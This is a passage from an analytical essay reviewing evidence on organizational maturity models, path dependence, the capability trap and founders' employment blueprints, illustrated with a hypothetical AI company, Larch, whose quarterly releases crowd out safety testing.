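Safety culture models have had less testing than software models. Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications from January 2000 to January 2017. Of these, 33 mainly developed or adapted a model, and four mainly applied one. Two mainly tested validity, which is whether the model measures what it is supposed to, and two mainly tested reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same answer. Eighteen of the 41 reported neither kind of test.

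Most of the tests that researchers did run were undemanding. In fourteen publications, they compared a model with other measures of safety, such as staff surveys, and asked employees whether it matched their own organization. Only four publications checked whether the parts of a model that should be related actually were. None of these checks tested the order of the levels. Employees might recognize their company in the description of level 3 even if it had never been at level 2.

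Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whom Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote, admitted in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether companies can climb such a scale. He called for studies that follow companies over many years.

Those studies would need a reliable way to tell what level a company is at, which is also hard. Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite work by Stian Antonsen, who compared a survey with qualitative research on the safety culture of one Norwegian oil and gas platform. The two descriptions differed dramatically. A company assessed by survey one year and by interview the next might seem to have changed level when only the method had changed.

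Software assessors agree more closely. El Emam and Goldenson report how well independent teams agreed when they rated the same processes under the ISO standard. They use kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two teams agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The median was 0.62, and three quarters of the values were above 0.44. These results are respectable by a common benchmark for doctors' diagnoses, which treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Inexperienced assessors gave less reliable ratings.

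Steijn, van der Beek and Groeneweg (2024) write in *Building bridges between safety culture science and practice* that researchers have validated Mark Fleming's five-level model in several industries, including construction and nuclear power, but that such work is often closer to safety climate than to safety culture. They find little progress on the question of whether the models help. Citing Fleming's own 2001 report on his model, they write that organizations using Hudson's ladder or the Bradley Curve rarely report the effects with any scientific rigour.

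In 2019, Steijn and colleagues approached Dutch experts on safety culture and interviewed the six consultants and five scientists who agreed to talk. None of the eleven described measuring a programme's effects after it had ended. In a few cases, the client had not asked for a follow-up or did not want to pay for one. Steijn and colleagues also describe a 2022 review of safety interventions that included no studies of safety culture as a way to reduce accidents, because none had a strong enough design. With so little follow-up, people could keep believing a false theory of how companies mature for decades.

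Roberts, Kelsey and colleagues (2012), in *Health and safety maturity in project business cultures*, examined safety performance in seven organizations that carry out projects. Good performance went with practices that suited the organization's existing culture, whatever that culture was, and they found no sign that it came from working towards an ideal "safety culture". Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that seven cases cannot establish a general rule. Still, the result is what one would expect if several paths can lead to equally good safety, and it fits poorly with a model that has only one path.

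### Does higher maturity mean fewer defects?

The best evidence for staged models comes from organizations' outcomes. If organizations at higher levels make fewer mistakes, the levels must reflect something real, even if parts of the order are wrong.

El Emam and Goldenson review a good deal of such evidence. In one company, projects that followed more of SEI's practices delivered software with fewer defects, after the researchers controlled for product size and staff ability. Among US Air Force contractors, more mature organizations came closer to their planned costs and schedules. In an SEI survey of 138 people from 56 organizations, respondents from organizations at higher maturity levels were more likely to describe their product quality and productivity as good or excellent, but these organizations were not clearly better at keeping to a budget.

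The results are mixed. A study of fifteen projects in one organization found weak effects, all in the expected direction. In the trials of the ISO standard, mature processes were linked to good performance mainly in organizations with more than 50 IT staff, and the evidence for smaller ones was limited. Other studies found that size made no difference, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to start-ups.

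Jones, of the firm Software Productivity Research, reported that defects fell by 90% between the bottom and the top of his seven-level scale. This is the most dramatic figure, but it should carry the least weight because many of the companies had never kept the necessary records. Staff reconstructed their past effort from memory, and Jones's firm estimated missing defect counts from those of similar companies.

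Selection bias affects all of this research, but not always in the same direction. Companies rarely publicize failed improvement programmes, so nearly all the published case studies are success stories, which makes maturity look more beneficial than it is. Statistical comparisons can understate its benefits, because immature organizations often don't count their defects and researchers have to leave them out. The remaining comparison, between fairly mature and very mature organizations, can miss a real difference between good and bad ones.

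The link between formal processes and fewer defects may not be entirely causal, because a rich and well-run company can afford both formal processes and excellent programmers. Controlling for the ability of the staff, as the study of defects did, deals with only part of this problem. The practices in these models probably do reduce defects, but nobody knows very precisely by how much. Two of the studies that El Emam and Goldenson describe also suggest diminishing returns, with the largest improvements coming from the first steps. If so, a late adopter could gain a lot well before it approached the highest levels.

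The newest figures are larger but not much more informative. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report Performance Results 2026* (2026) covers 24,246 appraisals between 2020 and 2025 under CMMI, the successor to SEI's model. The appraised organizations set themselves 83,379 improvement objectives, about three or four per appraisal, and reported achieving 88% of them. An organization that set modest goals would do very well by this measure, and the report includes no comparison with organizations that didn't use the model.

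Even a perfect study of the link between maturity and quality would not test the order in which companies adopt practices. Someone who sleeps better and exercises more will probably be healthier, whichever habit came first. Similarly, a link between maturity and quality supports having the practices, but provides little evidence about whether a company could have adopted them in a different order.

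Ordinary software defects also differ greatly from the hazards of a dangerous product. Most software defects are frequent and small, so a company can count them and learn from the trend. A company whose worst hazard is a rare disaster could reduce its everyday defects for years without learning whether it was any safer from that disaster.

### The same firms measured again

The closest thing to the long-term studies that Hale wanted comes from software security. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) lists activities that companies use to make their software harder to attack. Its creators interviewed companies and recorded what they did. They began in 2008 with nine companies (ADTmag, *BSIMM Enterprise Security Model Grows with More Real-World Data*, 2012), chosen for their reputation for good software security (Synopsys, *BSIMM Foundations Report*, 2022). They have since assessed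 many more and reassessed some.

By the ninth edition of BSIMM, 42 of the 120 participating firms had been assessed at least twice, on average 27 months apart. Each firm's score is how many of 116 listed activities it carries out. Between the first and second assessments, the score rose in 34 firms, stayed the same in three and fell in five. The average gain was 10.3 activities.

BSIMM assigns each activity to one of three levels. Adding up the published counts for the 42 firms shows what share of each level's activities the average firm had.

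| Level of activity | First assessment | Second assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 71% |
| 2 | 26% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |

Level 1 activities are the most common, as expected in a model built from observations of what firms do. But firms added activities at all three levels at once. At the second assessment, the average firm still lacked 29% of the level 1 activities but already had more than a third of those at level 2.

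An average could conceal some firms that adopted practices strictly in order, but others did not. At the first assessment, 13 firms used secure coding standards, a level 3 activity. Only nine firms had one particular level 2 activity in the same area of work, so at least four used the standards without it. This is consistent with a model that only describes what is common, but it is evidence against the claim that firms complete each level before starting the next.

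The scores also hide many changes in both directions. Nine firms began to track their compliance with security rules between the two assessments. In seven others, the activity had disappeared or the evidence for it had become too old to count, so the total rose by just two. Of the 116 activities, 14 were less common at the second assessment than at the first, and nine of those 14 were at level 3.

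Only five of the 42 firms had a lower overall score, which roughly fits the staged account's claim that falling back is rare. However, firms lost individual practices more often than that account implies. These losses were concentrated at level 3, as SEI would predict if firms had adopted advanced practices without the foundations for them. It could also be that advanced practices are expensive and firms drop them when money is short.

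The later history of coding standards supports effort as the explanation. Their use fell for several years and then jumped, and Synopsys suggests this was because automated testing had made them much easier to enforce. If so, their use recovered because they took less effort, and firms didn't have to reach a higher level first.

BSIMM offers one good candidate for a universal first step. All 120 firms had a group responsible for software security, and the assessors had never seen a firm carry out the activities successfully without one. This supports the advisers who told organizations at SEI's level 1 to set up a process group early. But a firm with nobody in charge of security is unlikely to volunteer for a security assessment, so the assessors would seldom have had the chance to see one succeed without such a group.

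The same problem affects the encouraging scores. The 42 firms chose to be assessed again, and a firm that had lost interest in security would probably not have paid for a second assessment. Many firms also use the assessments to guide their plans. The firms' progress therefore shows that a company can improve if it wants to and has a list to work from, but it doesn't show that companies mature as they get older.

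Averages for the whole group are even less useful for tracking firms over time, because the membership keeps changing. The average score fell from 36.7 in the sixth edition to 33.1 in the eighth because less experienced firms had joined, even though firms that returned for another assessment were improving. A press release on PR Newswire for the fifteenth edition reports that basic security training had dropped from 100% of firms in 2008 to 51.2%. The 100% refers to the nine admired companies with which BSIMM began, so the drop doesn't show a collapse in training.

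The SEI survey of 56 organizations gives a less favorable picture of what happens after an assessment. The researchers contacted people from organizations assessed at least a year earlier, so the sample did not depend on firms returning for a second assessment. About a quarter of the respondents said that nothing much had changed since the assessment, and 49% reported a lot of disillusionment over the lack of improvement. Few blamed the model, and only 4% thought the assessment had done more harm than good. The most common complaints were that improvement had taken longer than expected (77%) and that it had often suffered because the organization could not spare the time or resources (72%).

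## How can shipping first become hard to reverse?

Some of the organizations in SEI's survey that could not spare the time for improvement may just have had a busy year. Others may have worked in a way that kept using up the time they needed to change it. Two lines of research explain how this can happen. In path-dependence theory, a habit brings greater benefits the longer an organization keeps it, so the alternatives look steadily worse. Research on the capability trap describes habits whose results keep getting worse but that are painful to give up, because output drops as soon as anyone tries.

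### From an open choice to a fixed pattern

Sydow and colleagues say a path starts at a "critical juncture", when a choice sets off a process that rewards repeating it. Before its launch, Larch could have tested for two months, released its model to a few customers, or shipped at once. That choice can be as small as a salesman's promise of quarterly updates, or it can be large and deliberate. Matsushita, for example, secured films for the VHS video format through an agreement with major Hollywood studios that was crucial to defeating Sony's technically superior Beta format. The theory's key condition is that nobody can tell at the time where the choice will lead.

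In the self-reinforcing phase, people can still choose differently, but it gets harder over time. By lock-in, beliefs, norms and resources may all keep the pattern in place. Larch's staff might be unable to imagine a release without a fixed date, feel that any delay lets customers down, or lack the money and skills to work differently.

Most paths begin with a period of success, unlike escalating commitment, in which managers keep funding a project that was failing from the start. Quarterly releases may have suited Larch when its models were weak and users could report the faults. The same schedule becomes dangerous once a fault can do serious harm, but by then Larch has organized itself around quarterly releases.

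Past spending creates a path only if it makes Larch's next quarterly release cheaper or more profitable than the alternative. If Larch has spent $5 million on release software, that money is gone whether it ships quarterly or not.

### Four ways a release habit can feed itself

Sydow and colleagues identify four mechanisms that can drive the self-reinforcing phase. Suppose Larch hires people who ship quickly, buys tools that help them do it, and promotes those who meet deadlines.

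Coordination effects arise because a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Larch's sales team, data centre and promotions committee all plan around the quarterly release. A product team that takes three more weeks for testing disrupts everyone else's plans and misses the promotion round. Each department that adopts the calendar makes it harder to abandon. Sydow and colleagues cite newspaper companies that kept to their rules for producing a printed paper and so failed to exploit the internet.

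Two things are complementary when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose fast release tools used by people who like to ship are worth 10 to Larch, careful testing tools used by people who like to test would be worth 12, and a mismatched pair would be worth 4. Larch would gain 2 by changing both its tools and its staff, but after changing either one it would lose 6 until it changed the other. A manager who controls only the hiring budget would therefore be right to keep hiring people who like to ship.

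Learning effects occur when practice makes a task faster, cheaper and more reliable. After twelve releases, Larch's engineers are very good at releasing, but nobody has had much practice designing tests for dangerous behaviour. An hour of release work therefore produces more than an hour of test design does. The gap widens as long as Larch keeps spending those hours on releases, but not forever, because learning curves flatten.

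Adaptive expectations arise because people want to be on the winning side. Ambitious engineers join the release teams because they expect the promotions to go there. Those teams then have the best engineers and get the best results, which convinces the committee that it was right to promote from them. Testing can become neglected this way without anyone at Larch deciding that it is unimportant.

### How strong must the reinforcement be?

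The Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows that self-reinforcement alone does not produce lock-in. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Red stands for shipping on schedule, and black stands for holding a release until the tests are done.

If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red next is 2/3. The expected red share then stays at 2/3 however long the drawing goes on. If *r* of the *n* balls are red, the expected share after one more draw is

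(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*

A single early draw has therefore permanently raised red's expected share from 1/2 to 2/3. This is an average over many possible histories, and red still has a one in four chance of ending up in the minority. The chance that either colour takes over completely is zero. Obschonka (2014), in *Integrating Unlocking of Organizational Paths into an Agent-Based Simulation Model*, ran the urn six times for 100 draws each, and the shares settled at various levels after about 50 draws.

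Complete dominance needs stronger reinforcement. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes urns in which the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour raised to some power. If the power is above 1, one colour is eventually drawn every time. If it is below 1, the shares even out, whatever happened at the start. The table shows three cases, each beginning with one ball of each colour and a first draw of red.

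| Chance of a colour is proportional to | Chance that the next draw is red | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of its number of balls | 59% | Half red, half black |
| Its number of balls | 67% | Settles at a random share, on average 2/3 red |
| The square of its number of balls | 80% | One colour takes over, and in 88% of cases it is red |

Larch's release habit could therefore reinforce itself for years while the share of properly tested releases held steady at a third. The strength of the reinforcement also determines whether a worse option can win. Suppose each black ball is slightly more likely to be drawn than each red one, because testing works slightly better. If the chances are otherwise proportional to the number of balls, black eventually takes over, regardless of the early draws. With stronger reinforcement, either colour can win, so an unlucky start can lock in the worse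 one.

Nobody knows which row describes a real company. Gottfried and Grosskinsky admit that the strength of feedback can barely be measured in real systems. Since learning curves flatten, learning alone may be too weak to produce lock-in, which may require several mechanisms. Reinforcement is also built into the urn model from the first draw, whereas in an organization something has to start it. The model also leaves out managers, who might notice what is happening and change the rules.

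### Disputes over the theory

Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, complained that it was unclear why path dependence occurs in some cases and not others, how it differs from ordinary increasing returns, and what evidence could support a claim about it. They wanted a narrower definition, which Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, summarize in four conditions. The starting conditions must have very little influence, a chance event must select the path, a self-reinforcing mechanism must sustain it, and lock-in must follow unless an outside shock prevents it. The chance event must be unpredictable, unintended and "somewhat random".

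Under this definition, Larch would not count as path dependent if its founders had shipped first on purpose. Matsushita's deal with the studios seems not to qualify either. The definition keeps the term precise, but it excludes most of what companies do deliberately. That is a serious drawback if the question is whether a company can get stuck with a strategy it chose deliberately.

Vergne and Durand also doubt that case studies can establish path dependence, because a researcher can interpret almost any event as an accident or an outside shock. They prefer simulations, experiments and counterfactual models. Garud and colleagues reply that researchers make equally subjective choices when they build simulations, such as how much randomness to include.

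Garud and colleagues' main objection to path dependence is that it gives people too small a role. They think people create paths as well as follow them, and that lock-in is only a temporary stability. Pfizer's researchers noticed that a drug for high blood pressure had a side effect on erections, which led to Viagra. An outsider cannot tell whether they were lucky or were good at looking for side effects. People also set up self-reinforcing mechanisms on purpose, as Sun Microsystems did to promote its programming language Java. They can guard against such mechanisms too, as the Indian company Infosys did by building in ways to challenge its own entrenched beliefs.

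In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, a reply to a decade of criticism, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) agree that people's choices matter in all three phases, since even a locked-in pattern would fade if people stopped reproducing it. But they insist that the room for choice shrinks as the process goes on. They also say that lock-in is rare and that most routines never become path dependent. So the fact that a company shipped first is not, on its own, much reason to expect lock-in.

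They also cite a computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau to explain why the boss can't just order a change. In the simulation, formal authority held the self-reinforcing process back at first, but its influence faded and the process ended in lock-in anyway. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

Another study they describe, by Blagoev and Schreyögg, shows more clearly how lock-in works inside an organization. In an organization with extremely long working hours, recruitment, project pricing and internal meeting schedules had all adapted to those hours, so shorter hours would have meant new prices and a different kind of recruit. If Larch has set its prices on the assumption that no release ever waits for a test, it would face the same difficulty.

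### Telling lock-in from delay

Sydow and colleagues propose working backwards to show that an organization is path dependent. A researcher first has to find a rigid pattern and a better alternative that the organization fails to adopt, then identify the mechanism that reinforces the pattern, and finally trace the event that started it.

To see whether the cost of changing course is rising, a researcher needs to measure it at several dates. Suppose a month's pause for testing would have cost Larch 2% of its annual revenue in its first year and would cost 6% in its third. That increase would suggest lock-in, whereas a steady 2% would suggest mere delay, even if the dollar amount had tripled because the company had grown. Sydow and colleagues argue in their reply that self-reinforcement gives way to a more stable state once lock-in is complete, so the cost may eventually stop rising. A researcher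 who starts measuring after that could find a high but steady cost, and would need old contracts, budgets and job advertisements to see whether it had once been lower.

Giving Larch a larger budget and two quiet quarters would also help show whether it is locked in or only late. If it is only late, that should be enough for it to build its tests. If it is locked in, the extra people will probably end up working on the next release. A direct order from the top would be less informative, at least in the first few months, because orders from the top also worked at first in the simulation.

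Any such test needs a time limit. Garud and colleagues point out that even famous examples of lock-in end, as VHS did, so whether something counts as lock-in depends on the period considered. For Larch, a sensible period might be the time until its next model becomes seriously more dangerous. A historian would call a pattern that ends after three years temporary, but it may have lasted for that whole period.

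### The capability trap, loop by loop

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study organizations at MIT, spent a decade investigating why improvement programmes fail even when the methods are sound. Their 2001 paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as telecommunications, oil and cars. It uses "capability" to mean an organization's own ability to do its work, roughly how much it produces per hour of effort, not what an AI model can do. This ability builds up with investment and wears away without it, because machines age, procedures go out of date, and trained people leave.

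Their explanation has four feedback loops, all of which start from a gap between the output that managers want and the output they get.

In the "work harder" loop, managers respond to the gap by pressing people to work more hours. Output rises almost at once and the gap closes. When Larch falls behind on a release, its engineers work through the weekend and catch up.

In the "work smarter" loop, managers respond by investing in training or better methods. For example, Larch's engineers could spend a month automating the safety tests they now run by hand. Such investments also close the gap, and more permanently, but after a delay. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for simple processes, such as the output of a single machine, and several years for complex ones, such as product development.

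The "reinvestment" loop connects the other two. People have limited time, so when the pressure continues they spend less of it on improvement. Their abilities then decline, the gap grows, and the pressure rises again. The loop can also run the other way, with better abilities freeing more time for improvement.

The "shortcuts" loop explains why it so often runs the wrong way. Skipping maintenance or documentation frees time immediately, but abilities don't fall until later, so at first the shortcut seems to have no downside. If Larch's engineers leave a test undocumented, this release goes out sooner, but somebody has to reconstruct the test for the next one.

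Landry and Sterman's *The Capability Trap* gives another reason to expect decline rather than improvement. Working harder automatically takes time from improvement, because both use the same hours. But the hours that improvement frees go back into improvement only if managers choose to put them there, and managers may prefer to cut staff or raise targets.

The most careful field evidence comes from a division of an American carmaker that made electronic components. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares two programmes there, using company records and 64 interviews with 56 people. One programme aimed to reduce the time that parts spent in the factory. An early analysis found that a sample product took 18 days to make and that people or machines were adding value to it for only 0.5% of that time.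 Between 1988 and 1995, the average time fell from about 15 days to less than one, and the division saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

The other programme aimed to increase the output of product development by 50% in two years, and it missed most of its objectives. The same executive led both programmes, so leadership is unlikely to explain the difference. The delay before results appeared is a more likely explanation. At the pilot factory, production time fell by more than half in the first year, whereas the product development engineers had to learn new tools while keeping up with their old workload. Repenning and Sterman chose one clear success and one clear failure and interviewed people after both programmes had ended, which is a good way to find a mechanism but can't show how common it is.

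Safety work at an AI company is probably more like product development than manufacturing. If so, its benefits will be slow to appear, and the trap is a serious danger.

Landry and Sterman see the same pattern in the Washington Metro. A former general manager recalled that two thirds of the people booked for safety training would not turn up, because their managers wanted them for something more important. In January 2015, a passenger died of smoke inhalation in a tunnel. A federal review later that year found missed inspections, overdue maintenance, and dust and grime in the ventilation shafts. Landry and Sterman present the case as a reason for further research rather than proof, and warn that organizations can decline for other reasons.

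### A year without improvement

An invented model shows how the timing works. Let *C* be Larch's ability, with 1 as its normal level, and let *s* be the share of working time that it spends on improvement. Each month Larch loses 5% of its ability and gains some back through improvement:

*C*(*t* + 1) = 0.95 *C*(*t*) + 0.25 *s*

output = 100 *C* (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.20, the monthly gain of 0.05 equals the loss, so *C* stays at 1 and output at 80. Then a big customer complains about a late release, and Larch stops all improvement work for a year.

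| Month | Time on improvement | Ability | Output | Output if Larch never resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20% | 1.00 | 80 | |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 100 | |
| 5 | 0% | 0.77 | 77 | |
| 12, before reform | 0% | 0.54 | 54 | |
| 12, after reform | 20% | 0.54 | 43 | 54 |
| 15 | 20% | 0.61 | 48 | 46 |
| 19 | 20% | 0.68 | 54 | 38 |

Output jumps from 80 to 100 as soon as Larch makes the cut. It then falls below 80 by month 5 and to 54 by month 12. Total output over the first ten months is still slightly higher than it would have been without the cut, so a manager who leaves for a better job after nine months has a strong record.

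When Larch restores the 20%, output drops at once from 54 to 43, because a fifth of the staff's time goes back to improvement while their ability is still low. Output takes 7 months to pass 54 again and 44 months to get back within 5% of the original 80, nearly four times as long as the neglect lasted.

Without the reform, output would have kept falling below 54, and after three months the reform is ahead of where that decline would have led. Nobody at Larch can observe the decline, because the reform prevented it. Most managers would instead compare output with the 54 they had before the reform, and would wait seven months for any sign of success.

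Acting earlier avoids most of the damage, but it can look even worse. If Larch restores the 20% at month 5, output drops from 77 to 62 and takes 38 months to pass 77 again. The company is in far better condition than if it had waited until month 12, yet anyone who compares output with the month before the reform will call the reform a failure for three years. This may be one reason organizations wait for a crisis.

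The result is even worse if Larch puts only 10% of its time back into improvement at month 12. Output drops to 49 and then drifts down toward 45. That is too little time to maintain even the low level of ability that remains, so the managers conclude that improvement does not work.

The model is too optimistic about safety in one respect. In it, neglect reduces output within months, so managers get a warning. Landry and Sterman point out that many defects cause no breakdown and can accumulate unseen until there is an accident. If Larch stopped testing for dangerous behaviour, its output might stay at 100 indefinitely while the hazard grew. Managers would then have no visible decline to justify the dip in output from resuming testing.

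### Why managers give up during the dip

Under the equations, Larch would recover if it kept *s* at 0.20 and waited. According to Repenning and Sterman, organizations stay in the trap largely because of how managers interpret what they see.

When output is low, managers tend to blame their employees rather than a decision somebody made a year ago. Suppose they need six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. They apply pressure, and employees find two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping training and improvement. The managers see the six extra hours of work but not where they came from, so they overestimate the slack in the workforce by a factor of three and conclude that pressure works. When output falls months later, they assume that people have become lazy again.

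A reform that begins in such a company is unlikely to survive the dip. Managers see no improvement, decide they picked the wrong method, and look for another, which fails in the same way. Employees become cynical about each new programme and put less effort into it.

Promotions make this worse. Companies in the trap promote the people who rescue troubled projects because they depend on them, and those people go on to promote others like themselves. Someone whose careful tests prevent a crisis has no rescue to point to. At Larch, such promotions would strengthen the adaptive expectations that already draw ambitious engineers to the release teams.

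Pressure also leads people to hide problems, so a company can hold incident reviews every week and still not hear about its worst hazards. Engineers at one company had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". Engineers at another called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each concealed known defects and hoped that somebody else's would come out first.

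### How organizations get out

DuPont, which later introduced the Bradley Curve, found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment ran 10–15% less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game. Players ran an imaginary plant and found that planned maintenance raised costs and reduced running time before it improved either. They experienced this temporary setback in an afternoon, with no real output at stake, and were better prepared for it at work.

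Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants without it. The plants with the keenest managers may have joined first, which would exaggerate the effect. Company-wide cost cutting later took people away from the work and limited how far the programme could spread.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. One team, whose members had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane, did so in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year.

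Lima is an encouraging case, but employees' fear of losing their jobs may have contributed as much to its results as the game did. BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, and some employees left. Those who stayed had a strong reason to make the plant attractive to a buyer, and BP sold it in 1998.

Both companies prepared people for the dip in output, and Larch could do the same without a game. It could publish the expected fall before the reform begins, agree on a date for judging the results, and measure something that improves early, such as how many hours a test takes to run. It would also have to protect the hours that improvement frees, or people would spend them on meeting the next deadline.

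How an organization can escape a self-reinforcing path depends on the mechanism that sustains it. Sydow and colleagues think coordination effects are easier to undo than learning effects, if people are confident that everyone else will switch too. Larch could switch its whole release calendar on one announced date. But skill at releasing does not turn into skill at testing, so the new testers would need a subsidy until they caught up. Changing the tools and the staff in the same budget year would shorten the costly period in which they do not match.

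Replacing people may also help, though the evidence comes mostly from simulations. In Obschonka's simulation, employees learned from one another and tended to prefer colleagues with similar beliefs. When that preference was weak, replacing employees broke a path more effectively than moving them around inside the organization, but when it was strong, moving them worked better. Replacing the top managers helped in both cases. But the simulated organizations never escaped without an outside shock, and even a shock helped only if some employees still held different beliefs. If the same is true of real companies, Larch could benefit from keeping a few testers who hold on to different beliefs, even during years when nobody listens to them.

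## How long do founding choices last in start-ups?

Models of lock-in explain how a company could get stuck with an early pattern, but not how often real companies do. To find out, researchers have to record what founders intended and check years later what became of it. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies did roughly this for young technology companies in Silicon Valley, though it studied how they managed employees rather than hazards. Founders' choices shaped these companies for years, but about half of the companies moved away from them, and those that did were more likely to fail.

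### Asking founders what they had in mind

In 1994, the Stanford researchers identified 676 technology companies that had at least ten employees and were no more than ten years old. They approached 250, and 100 agreed to take part. Interviewers spoke to the chief executive, a founder and whoever ran personnel (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996, *The Road Taken*). They asked the founders whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and about two thirds could describe one. One founder instead called models "a source of failure for start-ups" and thought a company should succeed first and find its model later.

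The researchers sorted the answers by what would make employees stay, how the founder meant to choose them, and what would keep their work on track. A few combinations recurred, and the project eventually settled on five models. The last two columns of the table use figures from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which compared each founder's model with that of the chief executive at the time of the interviews.

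| Model | Why people stay | How the company picks them | What controls the work | Companies founded on it | Companies that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
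| Autocracy | Pay | Skills | The boss, directly | 5 | 3 |

Another 70 founders fitted none of the five. Larch has skilled engineers and no written rules, so it would probably count as an engineering company. If two of its engineers think a release is unsafe, they can try to persuade their colleagues, but no procedure requires anyone to delay the release.

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that two researchers coded the interviews independently and usually agreed. When an answer was unclear, they chose the engineering model, so that model may look more common than it was.

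### What the founder's model changed

The 1996 study had adoption dates for 25 personnel practices, such as training programmes, written job descriptions and background checks. For each practice, Baron and colleagues estimated how quickly companies without it adopted it, allowing for industry, headcount and age. At that point they were using four models, and they compared the other three with a "factory" model, in which people worked for pay under close management.

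The founder's model made a statistically significant difference to 18 of the 25 practices. Factory companies were slower to adopt almost everything. Companies on the commitment model hoped to keep people for a long time, so they were careful about whom they hired. They adopted background checks at about six times the factory rate.

This test of significance was lenient. A practice counted if any of the three models differed from the factory model by an amount that chance would produce less than one time in ten. With three comparisons for each practice, chance alone might make about seven of the 25 count. Eighteen is far more than that, but only 69 companies had complete data, so the size of any single effect is very uncertain.

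Headcount also made a significant difference to 18 practices, and larger companies were always quicker to adopt them. Age mattered for only seven, and for two of those, older companies were slower. This counts against the idea that a late starter will mature with time. These companies adopted formal practices much more because they grew or because their founders were inclined to than because they got older.

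A written affirmative-action plan, which sets out how an employer will recruit from under-represented groups, was the closest thing on the list to a compliance practice. Companies on the star model adopted one at nearly four times the rate of those on the factory model, though that estimate only just passed the lenient test. Adding 100 employees multiplied the rate by about two and a half. For this practice at least, the founder and the company's growth seem to have mattered about equally.

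Baron and colleagues also looked at how soon each company appointed a full-time personnel manager. Companies on the other three models did so at eight or more times the rate of companies on the factory model. But founders' employment models tended to go with particular business strategies, such as winning a technology race or keeping costs low. Once the researchers controlled for strategy, the difference fell to two or three times and was no longer statistically significant. The original difference may therefore have come from the founder's choice of strategy rather than the employment model.

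One company had no such manager until it had more than 300 employees. The founder and an assistant handled everything. The company hired a manager only after its failure to comply with equal-employment rules stalled a major government contract.

The most persuasive evidence that founding models last is that the founder's model predicted a company's personnel practices in 1994 better than the model of its chief executive at the time. This result also helps address the worry that founders interviewed may have described a plan that matched what their company later became. If people were tailoring their answers to the present, the 1994 chief executive's answers should have matched the company's practices best.

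The results that Baron and colleagues describe as "strong path dependence" are better evidence of imprinting, because the founders had their models from the beginning and the project did not measure whether leaving a model became harder each year.

### Half of the companies changed

For the 2006 study, the researchers had a larger sample and had tracked the companies until June 2001. A typical company was about six years old when the interviewers first visited, and in 49% of the companies the chief executive's model already differed from the founder's. If companies changed models at a steady rate, about 11% of those still using the founder's model would drop it each year, and a third of founders' models would last ten years.

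That rate is only a rough guide. A vague answer from a founder and a clear one from a successor could look like a change when there had been none, which would make the rate too high. But companies that changed their model and went out of business before 1994 could not be in the sample, which would make it too low. The interviews also recorded what leaders believed. Since current practices followed the founder's model more closely than the current chief executive's, leaders' views at some companies had probably changed before the companies' practices did.

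The staged account has some support, because many young companies do seem to become more formal. Eight companies began as bureaucracies, and 26 were bureaucracies by the time of the interviews. But only 12 of the 49 engineering companies became bureaucracies, while 25 kept their original model, and none of the 11 commitment companies became a bureaucracy. Anyone who argues that all companies develop through the same stages would have to explain why so many companies of a similar age had not done so.

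Companies that changed were more likely to fail. Hannan and colleagues counted a company as a failure if it closed, vanished without trace, or sold itself in circumstances that observers described as a failure. Of the 154 companies in this analysis, 28 failed. The table compares companies that changed with those that had neither changed their model nor brought in an outsider as chief executive. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published estimates.

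| What had changed | Failure rate, compared with no change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| The model only | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 9 times |
| An outsider as chief executive only | 0.9 times | 0.2 to 5 times |
| Both | 3.1 times | 1.0 to 9 times |

Changing the model therefore roughly tripled the risk of failure, but there were so few failures that the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Hiring an outsider had no appreciable effect. I would not rely much on that contrast, because only about 18 companies had hired an outsider and kept their model, and the range of plausible effects for them also includes a tripling.

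Most companies that changed their model survived, even at three times the risk of failure, because the risk was small to begin with. About 4% of companies in the whole sample failed each year. If half had changed their model, the yearly failure rate would be about 2% for those that hadn't and 6% for those that had, or 9% and 26% over five years.

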